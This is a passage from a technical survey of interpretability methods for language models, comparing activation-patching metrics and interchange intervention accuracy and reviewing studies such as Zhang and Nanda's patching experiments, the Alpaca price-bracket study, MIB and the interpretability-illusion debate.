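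Site A's recovery is (−0.5 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 44 percent. Site B's is 56 percent in three pairs and 0 in the fourth, for an average of 42 percent. The last two rows of the table assume that no third answer has any probability.

| Measure | Site A (%) | Site B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | 0 | 75 |
| Recovery of the logit difference | 44 | 42 |
| Recovery of the label's probability | 37 | 47 |
| Recovery of the KL divergence | 77 | 67 |

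IIA separates the sites completely, while the logit difference hardly distinguishes them. Site B does better on probability because probability rises most steeply around a tie, and interventions at site B cross a tie three times. Site A does better on KL divergence because the pair that site B leaves unchanged is still very far from the full effect.

IIA also depends on how far the label trailed before the intervention. If it had trailed by 3 logits instead of 4, the same shift of 3.5 would have put it ahead in every pair, and site A would have scored 100 percent.

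But the logit difference can also rise when the site carries no information about the label. Replacing a third site might disrupt the later layers so badly that all logits become equal. The difference would then go from −4 to 0, a recovery of 50 percent, which is higher than for A or B. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this because the network usually gives its original answer a high probability, which almost any damage will lower. They recommend checking the two logits separately. A swap could also put the label 4 logits ahead of the original answer while another word is ahead of both. Recovery would then be 100 percent, although the network gives neither answer.

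### When the source run is the wrong yardstick

The recovery formula makes sense only if a full effect would reproduce the source run, as when a swap between "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" should turn one city into the other. In the adding network, however, the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6) have the counterfactual label 12, while the source's own answer is 15. The logit difference between 12 and 6 on the source run therefore doesn't show how large that difference should be after the swap. A run on (4, 5, 3), whose correct answer is 12, would be a better reference.

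*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) deals with an extreme case of this problem, using the sentences about two names in GPT-2 small. As in one test of the S-Inhibition Heads, base and source differ only in the order of the first two names. The right answer is "Mary" in both, by about 3.5 logits on average, although a successful swap should make the model answer "John". The denominator of the recovery formula is therefore close to zero. The study divides by the base's value alone:

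fractional decrease = 1 − D(patched) / D(base)

Here D is Mary's logit minus John's. A decrease of 100 percent is a tie, and a complete reversal would be 200 percent. These are some of the results for the last token at layer 8:

| What the swap replaces | Average fractional decrease (%) | Swaps that flipped the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden activations | −8 | 0.0 |
| One learned direction in those activations | 46.7 | 4.2 |
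| The whole residual-stream vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| The direction that most shifts attention between the names | 111.5 | 45.1 |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

The study favors the graded measure because several components often contribute to one signal. Suppose the logit difference starts at 3.5 and each of three components removes half of that starting value. None of them can reverse the answer alone, but if their effects add up, together they bring the difference to −1.75 and reverse it.

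The arithmetic is right, but the direction in the second row is a poor example of such a component. Replacing all of the MLP's activations, including that direction, slightly strengthened the original answer. The study argues that the model doesn't normally use this direction, and calls its effect an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, attribute such illusions to the study's methods of training and evaluation. Either way, a steady shift of 47 percent alone does not show that a component normally supplies about half of the signal.

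The fourth row is odd too, because fewer than half of the answers flipped, although the study says that a value above 100 percent means the model prefers "John" more often than not. This may be because the study calculates the ratio for each sentence before averaging. If the model preferred "Mary" by only 0.5 logits in a sentence, a shift of 3.5 counts as a decrease of 700 percent, and a few such sentences can dominate the average. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how language models solve logic problems, instead scales its scores with logit differences averaged over all prompts, which makes tiny denominators less likely.

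Asiaee clips the recovery in each pair to between 0 and 1, because the confidence intervals require a bounded score. Clipping reduces the influence of outliers, but it also scores every shift away from the source as 0. If one pair moves all the way towards the source and another moves equally far away from it, the average is 0 before clipping and 0.5 after.

### Zhang and Nanda's experiments

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared these choices systematically, which they believed no one had done before. They repeated earlier patching experiments with different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt, always patching activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. The largest model had 6 billion weights.

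For factual recall, they used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, matched in length but with different answers. They corrupted the subject either with random noise, as in causal tracing, or by replacing it with the subject of the paired prompt. Then they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effects at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible under either metric when the subject was replaced. The peak was two to five times as high with noise across different numbers of restored layers.

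The metric changed which tokens seemed important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided them by the effects at its middle tokens:

| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio, measured by probability | Ratio, measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token clearly matters most when effects are measured by probability, but the middle tokens matter more with noise and the logit difference. This weakens Meng and colleagues' case that the model recalls facts mainly at the last token of the subject.

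The second set of experiments used 500 sentences about two names in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda counted an attention head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Two heads in this model are known to work against the right name. Replacing the second mention of the repeated name with the other name reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03, and the cut-off for detection was −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected, although both were detectable using the logit difference. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the probability of the original answer was only 0.0005. Neither head was detected using probability, but both could still be detected using the logit difference.

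Noise also seemed to disrupt the mechanism. On clean sentences, the heads that copy the answer gave 58 percent of their attention to the right name. When a name was replaced, they attended just as clearly to the other name. With noise, they gave 26 percent to one name and 21 percent to the other. Restoring the four S-Inhibition Heads recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement but only 49 percent of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda treat this as tentative evidence that noise puts the model in a state that normal inputs don't produce.

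But noise didn't always give sharper peaks. In GPT-J, a larger model, replacing the numbers in addition and subtraction problems concentrated the effects up to four times as strongly as noise did. Zhang and Nanda also explain why an earlier study of arithmetic found an extremely pronounced peak. That study divided the rise in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run, so a rise of 0.01 counted as 1,000 percent if the probability started at 0.001, but as 10 percent if it started at 0.1.

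Which words were corrupted could matter more than the metric or the method. When the researchers corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, every combination of metric and method missed at least two of the three heads that copy the answer. When they corrupted the first two names instead, nearly every combination found all three. They recommend replacing words rather than adding noise where possible, using the logit difference, and trying corrupting different words.

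Heimersheim and Nanda still trusted the logit difference most in 2024, but they suggested calculating several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. They think KL divergence can help when some heads work against the right answer. In that case, a set of components that includes half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can seem to restore the logit difference completely. KL divergence penalises deviations in both directions, though it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

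### Which answers compete

To calculate IIA, the researcher must decide which outputs can count as the network's answer. A classifier has a fixed list of labels. For the equality network, for example, the researcher compares only the logits for "true" and "false". A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the researcher can either take the token with the highest logit or compare only a few listed answers.

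Limiting the model's answer to a list of names affects the success rate even in runs without a swap, which may be why two studies reported such different rates for GPT-2 small on the sentences about two names. A list makes sense if the hypothesis is about which name the model chooses and not whether it produces a name at all, since an answer such as "the" would then be irrelevant.

However, a short list makes chance successes more likely. If a swap leaves the model's logits random, the counterfactual label will score higher than a single alternative half the time, but will almost never score highest among tens of thousands of tokens. The list also has to include the answers that rival hypotheses predict. In the earlier multiple-choice example, the base's options were X, C, P and A, and the swap should produce A if the site holds the position and D if it holds the letter. If the researcher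 lists only the base's four options, D can't be counted as the answer, and A may be counted even if the model ranks D first.

Some prompts have many correct answers. Zhang and Nanda used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where any ending above 45 is correct. They added up the probabilities of all these endings. For the logit difference, they summed the logits of the later years and subtracted the sum for the earlier years. If the two groups differ in size, this score loses the advantage of staying the same when every logit shifts by the same amount.

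Chang and colleagues let the definition of agreement in IIA depend on the task. For language models, they require the token with the highest logit to equal the label, which works for a letter or a one-token name. Free text needs a more complex rule. A researcher can compare the model's full answer with the label, but then has to decide whether "It's in Rome" matches "Rome". Checking only the first token is easier, but it treats "New York" and "New Delhi" as the same answer. A person or another language model can judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but the judge's mistakes affect the score. If the judge accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, even an inert site will score about 5 percent on impactful pairs.

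Graded measures have a similar problem with long answers. The log probability of a phrase is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Longer phrases tend to have lower totals, so a comparison of "Rome" with "New York City" partly reflects their length. Comparing each phrase's total after the swap with its total before the swap avoids this.

### Graded effects for the search, exact agreement for the test

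In Geiger and colleagues' formal theory, IIA is one of many ways to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. A measure can use any function that compares the algorithm's states with the network's, any distribution over interventions, and any statistic that summarises the results. Probability, logit difference and KL divergence therefore also qualify.

They illustrate the definition with an algorithm that can add only multiples of ten, which approximates one that adds any whole numbers. Rounding 17 and 25 down to 10 and 20 gives a sum of 30, while the true sum of 42 rounds down to 40. This error of 10 occurs whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens in 45 percent of cases, so the average error is 4.5. The rate of exact agreement would be 55 percent, and it would be the same if every error were 1,000 instead of 10.

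Exact agreement tests more directly whether a site holds a particular variable. Interventions at site A never produce the answer that the high-level model predicts. A recovery of 44 percent shows that the site has some influence, but many hypotheses would predict that. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer continuous metrics, but they consider discrete ones a good fit for confirming a hypothesis because what ultimately matters is whether the model gets the answer right.

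A graded measure is more useful while the researcher is still looking for the site. Suppose the network stores the variable in two places, and swapping either one moves the label from 4 logits behind to 0.5 behind. Each site has an IIA of 0, so a researcher searching by IIA would discard both. If their effects add up, swapping both from the same source puts the label 3 logits ahead, and the IIA rises to 100 percent. IIA can therefore confirm a variable spread over several sites only if the researcher already knows which sites to swap together.

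Effects aren't always additive, though. Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at once and compared the result with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Restoring the layers together gave a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively. Layers that seem unimportant individually, even on a graded measure, can matter a great deal together.

Chang and colleagues use both kinds of measure. When they match variables to sites, they usually measure changes in output probabilities. They then choose the final intervention by its IIA on a second set of pairs and report its IIA on a third. On a multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, the sites they found this way scored within 3.5 percentage points of a full search with DAS. When they used the matches only to decide where to run DAS, accuracy stayed close to that of the full search and running time fell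 by a factor of about 20.

Their final step also scales the swap, multiplying the difference between the source and base values by a number chosen to maximise IIA. If the logits respond in proportion, multiplying the swap at site A by 1.2 would produce a shift of 4.2 logits instead of 3.5 and raise the site's IIA from 0 to 100 percent. But the inserted value may then be one that no input produces, so a high score is weaker evidence that the network itself uses the site in this way.

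## Tests on pretrained language models (2023 to 2026)

In early tests, researchers mostly trained or fine-tuned the network for the task themselves. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, instead looked for an algorithm inside Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights that already followed written instructions. They knew of no earlier work that had applied such methods to a large general-purpose model. Alpaca is small and old by current standards, and later studies have used models with up to 405 billion weights. A benchmark now compares scores across several tasks.

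### Alpaca and the price bracket

Wu and colleagues told Alpaca to say yes only if something costs between two amounts, such as 3.00 and 8.00 dollars, and otherwise no, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right on 85 percent of these prompts. They kept the two amounts 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range.

They considered four algorithms, all of which always give the correct answer:

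- Left boundary: one true-or-false variable records whether the price is above the lower limit. The last step also checks the upper limit.
- Left and right boundary: two true-or-false variables, one for each limit. The last step answers yes if both are true.
- Midpoint distance: the variable is the midpoint of the bracket. The last step checks whether the price is within half a bracket's width of it.
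- Bracket identity: the variable is the pair of limits, and the last step compares the price with both.

Suppose both prompts have limits of 3.00 and 8.00, and the price is 1.00 in the base and 9.50 in the source. The answer to both is no. Swapping the left-boundary variable makes the counterfactual label yes, because the source's price is above the lower limit and the base's price is below the upper limit. The other two algorithms predict no, because the midpoint and the limits are the same in both prompts.

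The researchers searched 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They learned a rotated subspace at each site and extended the method to also learn how many dimensions to swap. Successful variables ended up with 5 to 10 percent of the vector's 4,096 dimensions.

| Algorithm | Best IIA (%) | IIA with a random rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 90 | about 50 |
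| Left and right boundary | 86 | about 50 |
| Midpoint distance | 70 | about 60 |
| Bracket identity | 72 | about 60 |

An IIA above the model's own accuracy is possible because a swap can happen to correct an error. Each score is the best of many sites and three training runs. This inflates the scores somewhat, but it applies to all four algorithms, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. The boundary variables also appeared in a more orderly pattern, strongest around layer 10 shortly after the price, and again in later layers at the last token.

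Wu and colleagues then tested the subspaces on prompts they had not used for training. A left-boundary subspace trained only on the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 94 percent on that bracket and 95 percent on the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51. For the two-boundary algorithm, IIA was 83 percent both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". But the new answer words reduced the scores in the top layers at the last token, which suggests that those sites hold the boundary checks mixed with the answer word.

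These checks matter because a flexible search can find apparent structure even in a network that can't do the task. In a copy of the model with random weights, the learned subspaces reached an IIA of up to 69 percent, about the same as always giving the most common label, but their IIA fell to 0 on all the new kinds of prompt.

The two-boundary algorithm's IIA of 71 percent on prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wu and colleagues compare it with the model's accuracy of 0 on those prompts and suggest that the model uses the same mechanism there and narrowly misses the right answer. But the task has only two possible answers, so a wrong answer becomes right whenever the swap should reverse the label. A site with no effect on the output would therefore pass all of these impactful pairs. If half the pairs were impactful, the baseline would be 50 percent,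 not 0.

The study gives good evidence that Alpaca checks the price against the limits and passes the results on. It also gives evidence against the two rejected algorithms, although the search may have missed them, and it provides no evidence against algorithms that nobody proposed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

### Who believes what is in the cup

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied a longer algorithm and tested most of it by swapping both whole vectors and learned subspaces. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing. The main model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, was right on 95 percent of these stories, and the version with 8 billion weights was right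 on 35 percent.

The hypothesised algorithm is:

1. Mark each character, container and drink as first or second, in order of appearance.
2. With each drink, store the marks of its character and container, along with the drink's own mark.
3. Look up the marks of the character and container in the question, and find the drink stored with the same two marks.
4. Take that drink's mark and use it to fetch the word.

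Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks" because attention at a later token retrieves information that the model stored at an earlier one.

The base is the story about Bob and Carla, with the question of what Carla believes the cup contains. The answer is "coffee", the second drink. The source has the same question, but Carla comes first in the story and her cup holds tea. The site is the vector at the last token, the colon after "Answer".

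| What the vector at the colon holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The drink's mark ("first") | beer |
| The drink itself | tea |
| The name "Carla" | coffee |
| Nothing the model uses (inert) | coffee |

When the researchers swapped the whole vector at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. After layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 pairs. So the model seems to hold the mark first and fetch the word between layers 52 and 56. Swaps of learned subspaces gave the same result, but the whole-vector swaps are more convincing because they involve no training that could fit the labels. With 80 successes in 80 independent pairs, the true rate is above about 96 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

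To test step 2, Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of the two sentences in the source and replaced each drink's vector with the vector of the same word in the other story. Because the words were the same, only what the model had stored with them could change the answer. When they did this in layers 33 to 38, the model answered with the other drink, as the algorithm predicts.

Another test swapped the vectors at the characters and containers. If the drinks keep their old vectors, their stored marks no longer match the new marks in the question, so the model should choose the wrong drink. It did so in layers 20 to 34. If the model can recompute the drinks' vectors, both sets of marks change together and the answer should stay the same. In that version, the swap no longer reliably produced the wrong drink. This is a good check on the algorithm because it tests predictions about both when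 the answer changes and when it doesn't.

In a harder version, an extra sentence states that one character can see what the other does. The researchers used a source in which the character can see, and a swap worked if it changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink. Swapping the vectors of the extra sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the question and answer worked after layer 31. From layer 24 to layer 31, neither worked alone, but swapping both together did. Prakash and colleagues think the model needs two matching copies of a label for who sees whom, one at the extra sentence and one at the question and answer. If so, a search over single sites would wrongly suggest that the information disappears for several layers.

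They could not determine what the model retrieves once the two copies match, though they suspect it is the mark of the character being watched. They didn't run swaps on the three-character version in which characters can see each other, because none of the three models they studied solved it consistently.

Whole-vector swaps at the last token also worked on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs, in almost the same layers and even between unrelated stories. In one example, the source's answer is "thrilling plot", the first of its two options, and the swap changes the base's answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the base's first option. The most important negative result is that the subspace that holds the mark is very different in the two datasets. The algorithm may therefore be general while its variables are stored differently for different kinds of text. Similarly,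 explaining the 2020 MoNLI results seemed to require a separate variable for each family of nouns.

### How high the scores go in MIB

*MIB* measures IIA for several tasks and models, and also includes the position of an answer as a variable. On multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. The benchmark also tests the carry in two-digit addition, and the continent, country and language of cities in RAVEL.

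The table shows the results for Llama-3.1. The column for inert sites is derived from how the researchers built the pairs, not taken from the benchmark, and assumes that each kind of pair counts equally.

| Task and variable | Inert site (%) | Whole vector, average layer (%) | Whole vector, best layer (%) | Best selected part of a vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiple choice, position | 33 | 46 | 68 | 91 |
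| Simple multiple choice, answer | 0 | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Science questions, position | 33 | 47 | 72 | 84 |
| Science questions, answer | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition, carry | 25 | 35 | 45 | 65 |
| City, continent | 50 | 53 | 62 | 83 |
| City, country | 50 | 47 | 53 | 64 |
| City, language | 50 | 47 | 57 | 70 |

The scores of 100 percent are the least interesting, because the answer variable's counterfactual label is the source's own answer. Replacing the whole vector at the last token in a late layer is therefore bound to produce that label. The position variable is a better test, because some pairs change both the position of the right option and the letters, and on those pairs its label differs from both the base's answer and the source's. Swapping whole vectors produced the position variable's label in up to 72 percent of cases in Llama-3.1 and 77 percent in Gemma-2, but in 99 percent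 in Qwen-2.5. Qwen-2.5 must therefore have a layer at which the vector carries the position but not yet the letter, and showing this doesn't require a learned subspace.

Swapping whole vectors can't work well on the cities, because half of the questions are about an attribute that should stay the same. Even the best subspaces got only 64 percent for the country in Llama-3.1 and 67 percent in Gemma-2, not far above the 50 percent that an inert site gets. An IIA of 65 percent is a weaker result for the country than for the carry, because the carry score is much further above its floor.

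### The carry in two-digit sums

In one pair that tests the carry, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The source has no carry, so the swap should change the answer from 42 to 32. The researchers used equal numbers of random pairs and pairs for which the answer should always change. Half of the random pairs should leave the answer unchanged, so the floor is about 25 percent.

The tests covered the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. In Gemma-2, no method scored above 44 percent even at its best layer, and the paper describes the results as at chance. It reports only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1, although the 65 percent score is well above what an inert site would score. One likely reason for the difference is that Llama-3.1 reads a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma-2 reads each digit separately.

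The researchers suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. The second possibility is hard to rule out. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports substantial improvements on this part of the benchmark from methods that use nonlinear transformations as well as rotations, but more flexible methods also have more freedom to fit the labels.

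Chang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time, to add four-digit binary numbers, and they located the carries in it accurately. Column addition is the obvious way to program this task, but a language model learns arithmetic from text and may do it without a separate carry.

### What a moderate score can mean

Nobody wrote the algorithm that a pretrained model uses, so researchers have no known answer to check a hypothesis against. When a hypothesis correctly predicts the model's output on only 65 or 70 percent of swaps, the hypothesized algorithm might be wrong, or it might be right but tested at the wrong site. The model might also use several mechanisms, so that the hypothesis is right for some inputs or accounts for part of the answer on each input.

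The outputs of the failed swaps help to tell these apart, so it is useful to record them as well as count the failures. If the model usually still gives the base's answer after a swap, the site may be wrong, or the model may be using another copy of the information. If the output consistently changes to what another algorithm predicts, that algorithm is a better candidate. Several competing outputs suggest a mixture. It also helps to look at which inputs fail. If swaps succeed only when the model uses the hypothesised algorithm on both the base and the source, an IIA of 70 percent means that it uses the algorithm on about 84 percent of inputs, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.70.

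In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) built such mixtures into the high-level model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. As in the first adding network, the numbers could be added in any order. The researchers tested whether each layer held one number separately, the sum of two, or the total.

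Up to layer 4, the model held all three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In the layers between, every informative hypothesis was only partly right, so a moderate score for "this layer holds x separately" in layer 7 may come from testing it during the transition. The sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other two partial sums, probably because attention at the second number can use the first number but not the third. The total had a perfect score at every layer, but this is not very informative, because a site that carries everything the answer depends on always passes.

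Pîslar and colleagues therefore allow different inputs to have different algorithms. For example, the high-level model might add x and y first when x is small, and y and z first when x is larger. To choose the groups, they:

1. Run the swaps for each algorithm on all pairs of inputs.
2. For each algorithm, collect as many inputs as possible while keeping the average IIA among them above a threshold.
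3. Assign the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat with the others.
4. Give any remaining inputs the uninformative model that has only the total.

They define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs to which it assigns an informative algorithm. A lower IIA threshold allows a stronger hypothesis, so a researcher can report what share of inputs an explanation covers at thresholds of 100, 95 or 80 percent instead of a single score. On the sums, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms at thresholds of 90 percent or higher, but there was no difference at 80 percent.

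Part of this gain is automatic. The first group already matches the best coverage that a single algorithm achieves in this search, so adding more groups can only increase coverage.

Their second task shows why the groups need impactful pairs. GPT-2 small had to evaluate 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". With a threshold of 100 percent, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, and one combination covered 75 percent. An inert site could reach both figures. Let X′ be the value of X after any "not" directly in front of it. X′ is true in 32 of the expressions, and swaps among these should never change the answer. Of the other 32, 16 have a "not" directly in front of X, and swapping that "not" among them shouldn't change the answer either. Together, these make up 48 of the 64 expressions, or 75 percent. Another combination covered 88 percent, which is more than an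 inert site could reach in this way.

The groups would be more convincing if a simple rule predicted a new input's group, as Li and colleagues' classifier did for their buckets. Pîslar and colleagues don't test this. Both of their tasks use a model fine-tuned for the task.

### Several mechanisms on the same input

Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied the idea of combining algorithms to pretrained models that look up words in a list of statements. Their results also limit what can be concluded from the belief study. A model can rely on "first" and "second" when there are only two characters, but in lists of 20 clauses, position is reliable only near the beginning and end.

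They didn't sort inputs into groups. In their high-level model, position, the name in the question and a direct pointer to the answer all contribute to every prediction. If a swap brings in position p, a name from clause n and a pointer to clause r, the score of clause i is

Yᵢ = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · 1{i = n} + w₃ · 1{i = r}

Here N is a bell curve centred on p, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The width σ depends on p, so position can be vague in the middle of the list. The weights w₂ and w₃ also depend on the clause. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. The researchers learned these numbers from swaps in Gemma-2-2B-it at the last token, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

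They then removed one mechanism at a time. A question could ask for any of three words in each clause, and the table gives the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities for each word.

| High-level model | Question about the first word | Question about the second word | Question about the third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the name | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
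| Without the pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Every clause equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The pattern makes sense given how attention works. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea" because "tea" comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can't find "Tim" by searching for a vector with information about tea, so it needs a pointer. When the answer is the last word, the vector at that word can already contain information about the earlier words, so the model can find it using the name alone. An experimenter who asked only about last words could have left out the pointer and hardly noticed a difference.

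Position did not explain many answers in the middle of the list, but the intervention targeted the right site, since the same vector carried all three signals. Most answers that none of the three signals predicted exactly were still close to the clause that position indicated.

The similarity of 0.95 shows how well the formula predicts the model's average behaviour, not how often it predicts a particular answer. The researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 150 swaps for each combination of p, n and r, and considered only the words in the list. The score is therefore not an IIA and can't be compared with the scores from Alpaca or MIB.

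The mixture also depends on the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the clauses, small amounts hardly changed the balance between the mechanisms. With more filler, the model relied less on the name and slightly more on position, but the position information also became less precise. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no usable position information for clauses in the first half of the list, except the first.

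## Disputes over what a high score shows (2023 to 2026)

Since 2023, researchers have disputed how much a high score proves. Two objections apply only when training chooses which part of a vector to swap. The chosen part may act through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, or the training may be flexible enough to fit almost any algorithm. Two others also apply to swaps of whole vectors. A swap can put the network into a state that no input produces, and IIA checks only the final output.

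### A direction that wakes a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda illustrate the first objection with a network that has one input x and three hidden units:

h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x, which seems to reach it through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant because it is 0 on every input.

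Suppose the base is 1, the source is 5, and the hypothesis is that the site holds x, so the counterfactual label is 5. We can swap single units or, as DAS might, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The source's h₁ is 4 higher than the base's, and swapping along this direction adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂.

| What the swap replaces | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
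| h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The direction between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap gives the right label for every base and source, so this direction has an IIA of 100 percent, the same as h₃. This direction carries information about the source through h₁ and affects the output through h₂, although neither unit does both. A search that rewards only correct labels could select either this direction or h₃.

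Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about two names. The layer-8 MLP lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the later heads they influence, but in earlier experiments it contributed little to the task. DAS nevertheless found a direction in the MLP's hidden activations that shifted the model towards the other name.

These 3,072 activations affect the rest of the model only through a matrix of weights that turns them into 768 numbers. The matrix therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes to the activations within it have no effect. Any direction splits into a part inside the null space, which is disconnected like h₁, and a remainder that can affect the output. If the direction works in the ordinary way, the remainder alone should do about as well as the whole direction.

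The table gives the fractional decrease in the logit difference, with the share of flipped answers in brackets. A decrease of 100 percent means the names are tied. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is the one that the three main name-copying heads do not respond to.

| Location of the learned direction | Whole direction (%) | Connected part only (%) | Disconnected part only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
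| Layer-8 MLP | 46.7 (4.2) | 13.5 (0.2) | 0 (0.0) |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7 (74.8) | 127.5 (63.1) | 13.9 (0.4) |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on its disconnected part, while the residual stream direction's effect hardly depends on such a part at all. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so memorised training examples can't explain the difference.

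Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights. They swapped values along this direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This shifted the logits more than swapping along the direction in the real MLP had. They conclude that such directions depend more on the MLP's position in the network than on what it has learned. The argument is persuasive because random weights can't contain a learned variable for name position.

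They also ran an experiment on facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, training a direction in an MLP of GPT-2 XL for each pair of facts. Swapping the activation along that direction often changed the model's answer to the source's, but swapping only the connected part of the direction, or the whole MLP activation, did not. They showed that rewriting one layer's weights to insert a fact, as Meng and colleagues had done, has nearly the same effect as a related intervention on one direction. The edit can therefore succeed through a dormant pathway even if the layer never stored the original fact.

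Whole-vector swaps avoid this particular problem. Replacing all three hidden units in the small network gives (5, 0, 5), which leaves h₂ dormant.

### Is the pathway an illusion?

Wu and colleagues reply that these are facts about distributed representations and shouldn't count as illusions. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises.

They first argue that the null-space test would also reject h₃, the site that everyone accepts. The part of the h₃ direction outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this vector in the swap raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so most of the effect seems to come from the disconnected part.

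However, this vector's length is less than 1, and the formula for swapping a direction requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues say rescaling it would strengthen their case, but the rescaled swap gives an output of 5, with no loss. The direction between h₁ and h₂ then passes the test too. The network has a single output, so only one direction, (0, 2, 1), remains outside the null space, and the test uses it whichever direction we start from. This example therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2, 768 dimensions remain, and the results for the MLP and the residual stream clearly differ.

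Their second argument is stronger. We can rewrite the output of the small network as

2h₂ + h₃ = (h₁ + h₂) + (h₂ + h₃ − h₁)

On every input, the first bracket equals x and the second equals 0, so it is just as correct to say that the input reaches the output through h₁ + h₂ while the other terms cancel out. Wu and colleagues regard both descriptions as valid abstractions of the same network.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation can exchange the roles of the two directions in the small network. For GPT-2, they argue that attention heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs, so a description that mixes them is less natural. They also expect most MLPs between two communicating components to contain such a direction, and consider it implausible that all these MLPs have strong signals that happen to cancel out. This is a reasonable argument about which description is more likely,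 but they admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true description.

The GPT-2 results are also weaker evidence against IIA than against the logit difference, because someone choosing a site by IIA would have chosen the residual stream over the MLP. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their own search gave an IIA of 4 percent in the MLP and 70 percent in the residual stream, so the two groups agree on the measurements. Even with 100 dimensions instead of one, Makelov and colleagues flipped only 13 percent of answers in the MLP, compared with 89 percent in the residual stream.

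Swapping facts changed answers much more often, but each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction can succeed just by returning the source's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. In the small network, a dormant pathway can produce a perfect IIA, but neither experiment shows such a pathway producing a high IIA on new inputs in a language model.

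Both groups' results favour testing in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend it because every component's update at a token passes through it, so no earlier component's signal can bypass the tested site at that token. In contrast, signals from attention heads can bypass an MLP.

### When the map does the algorithm's work

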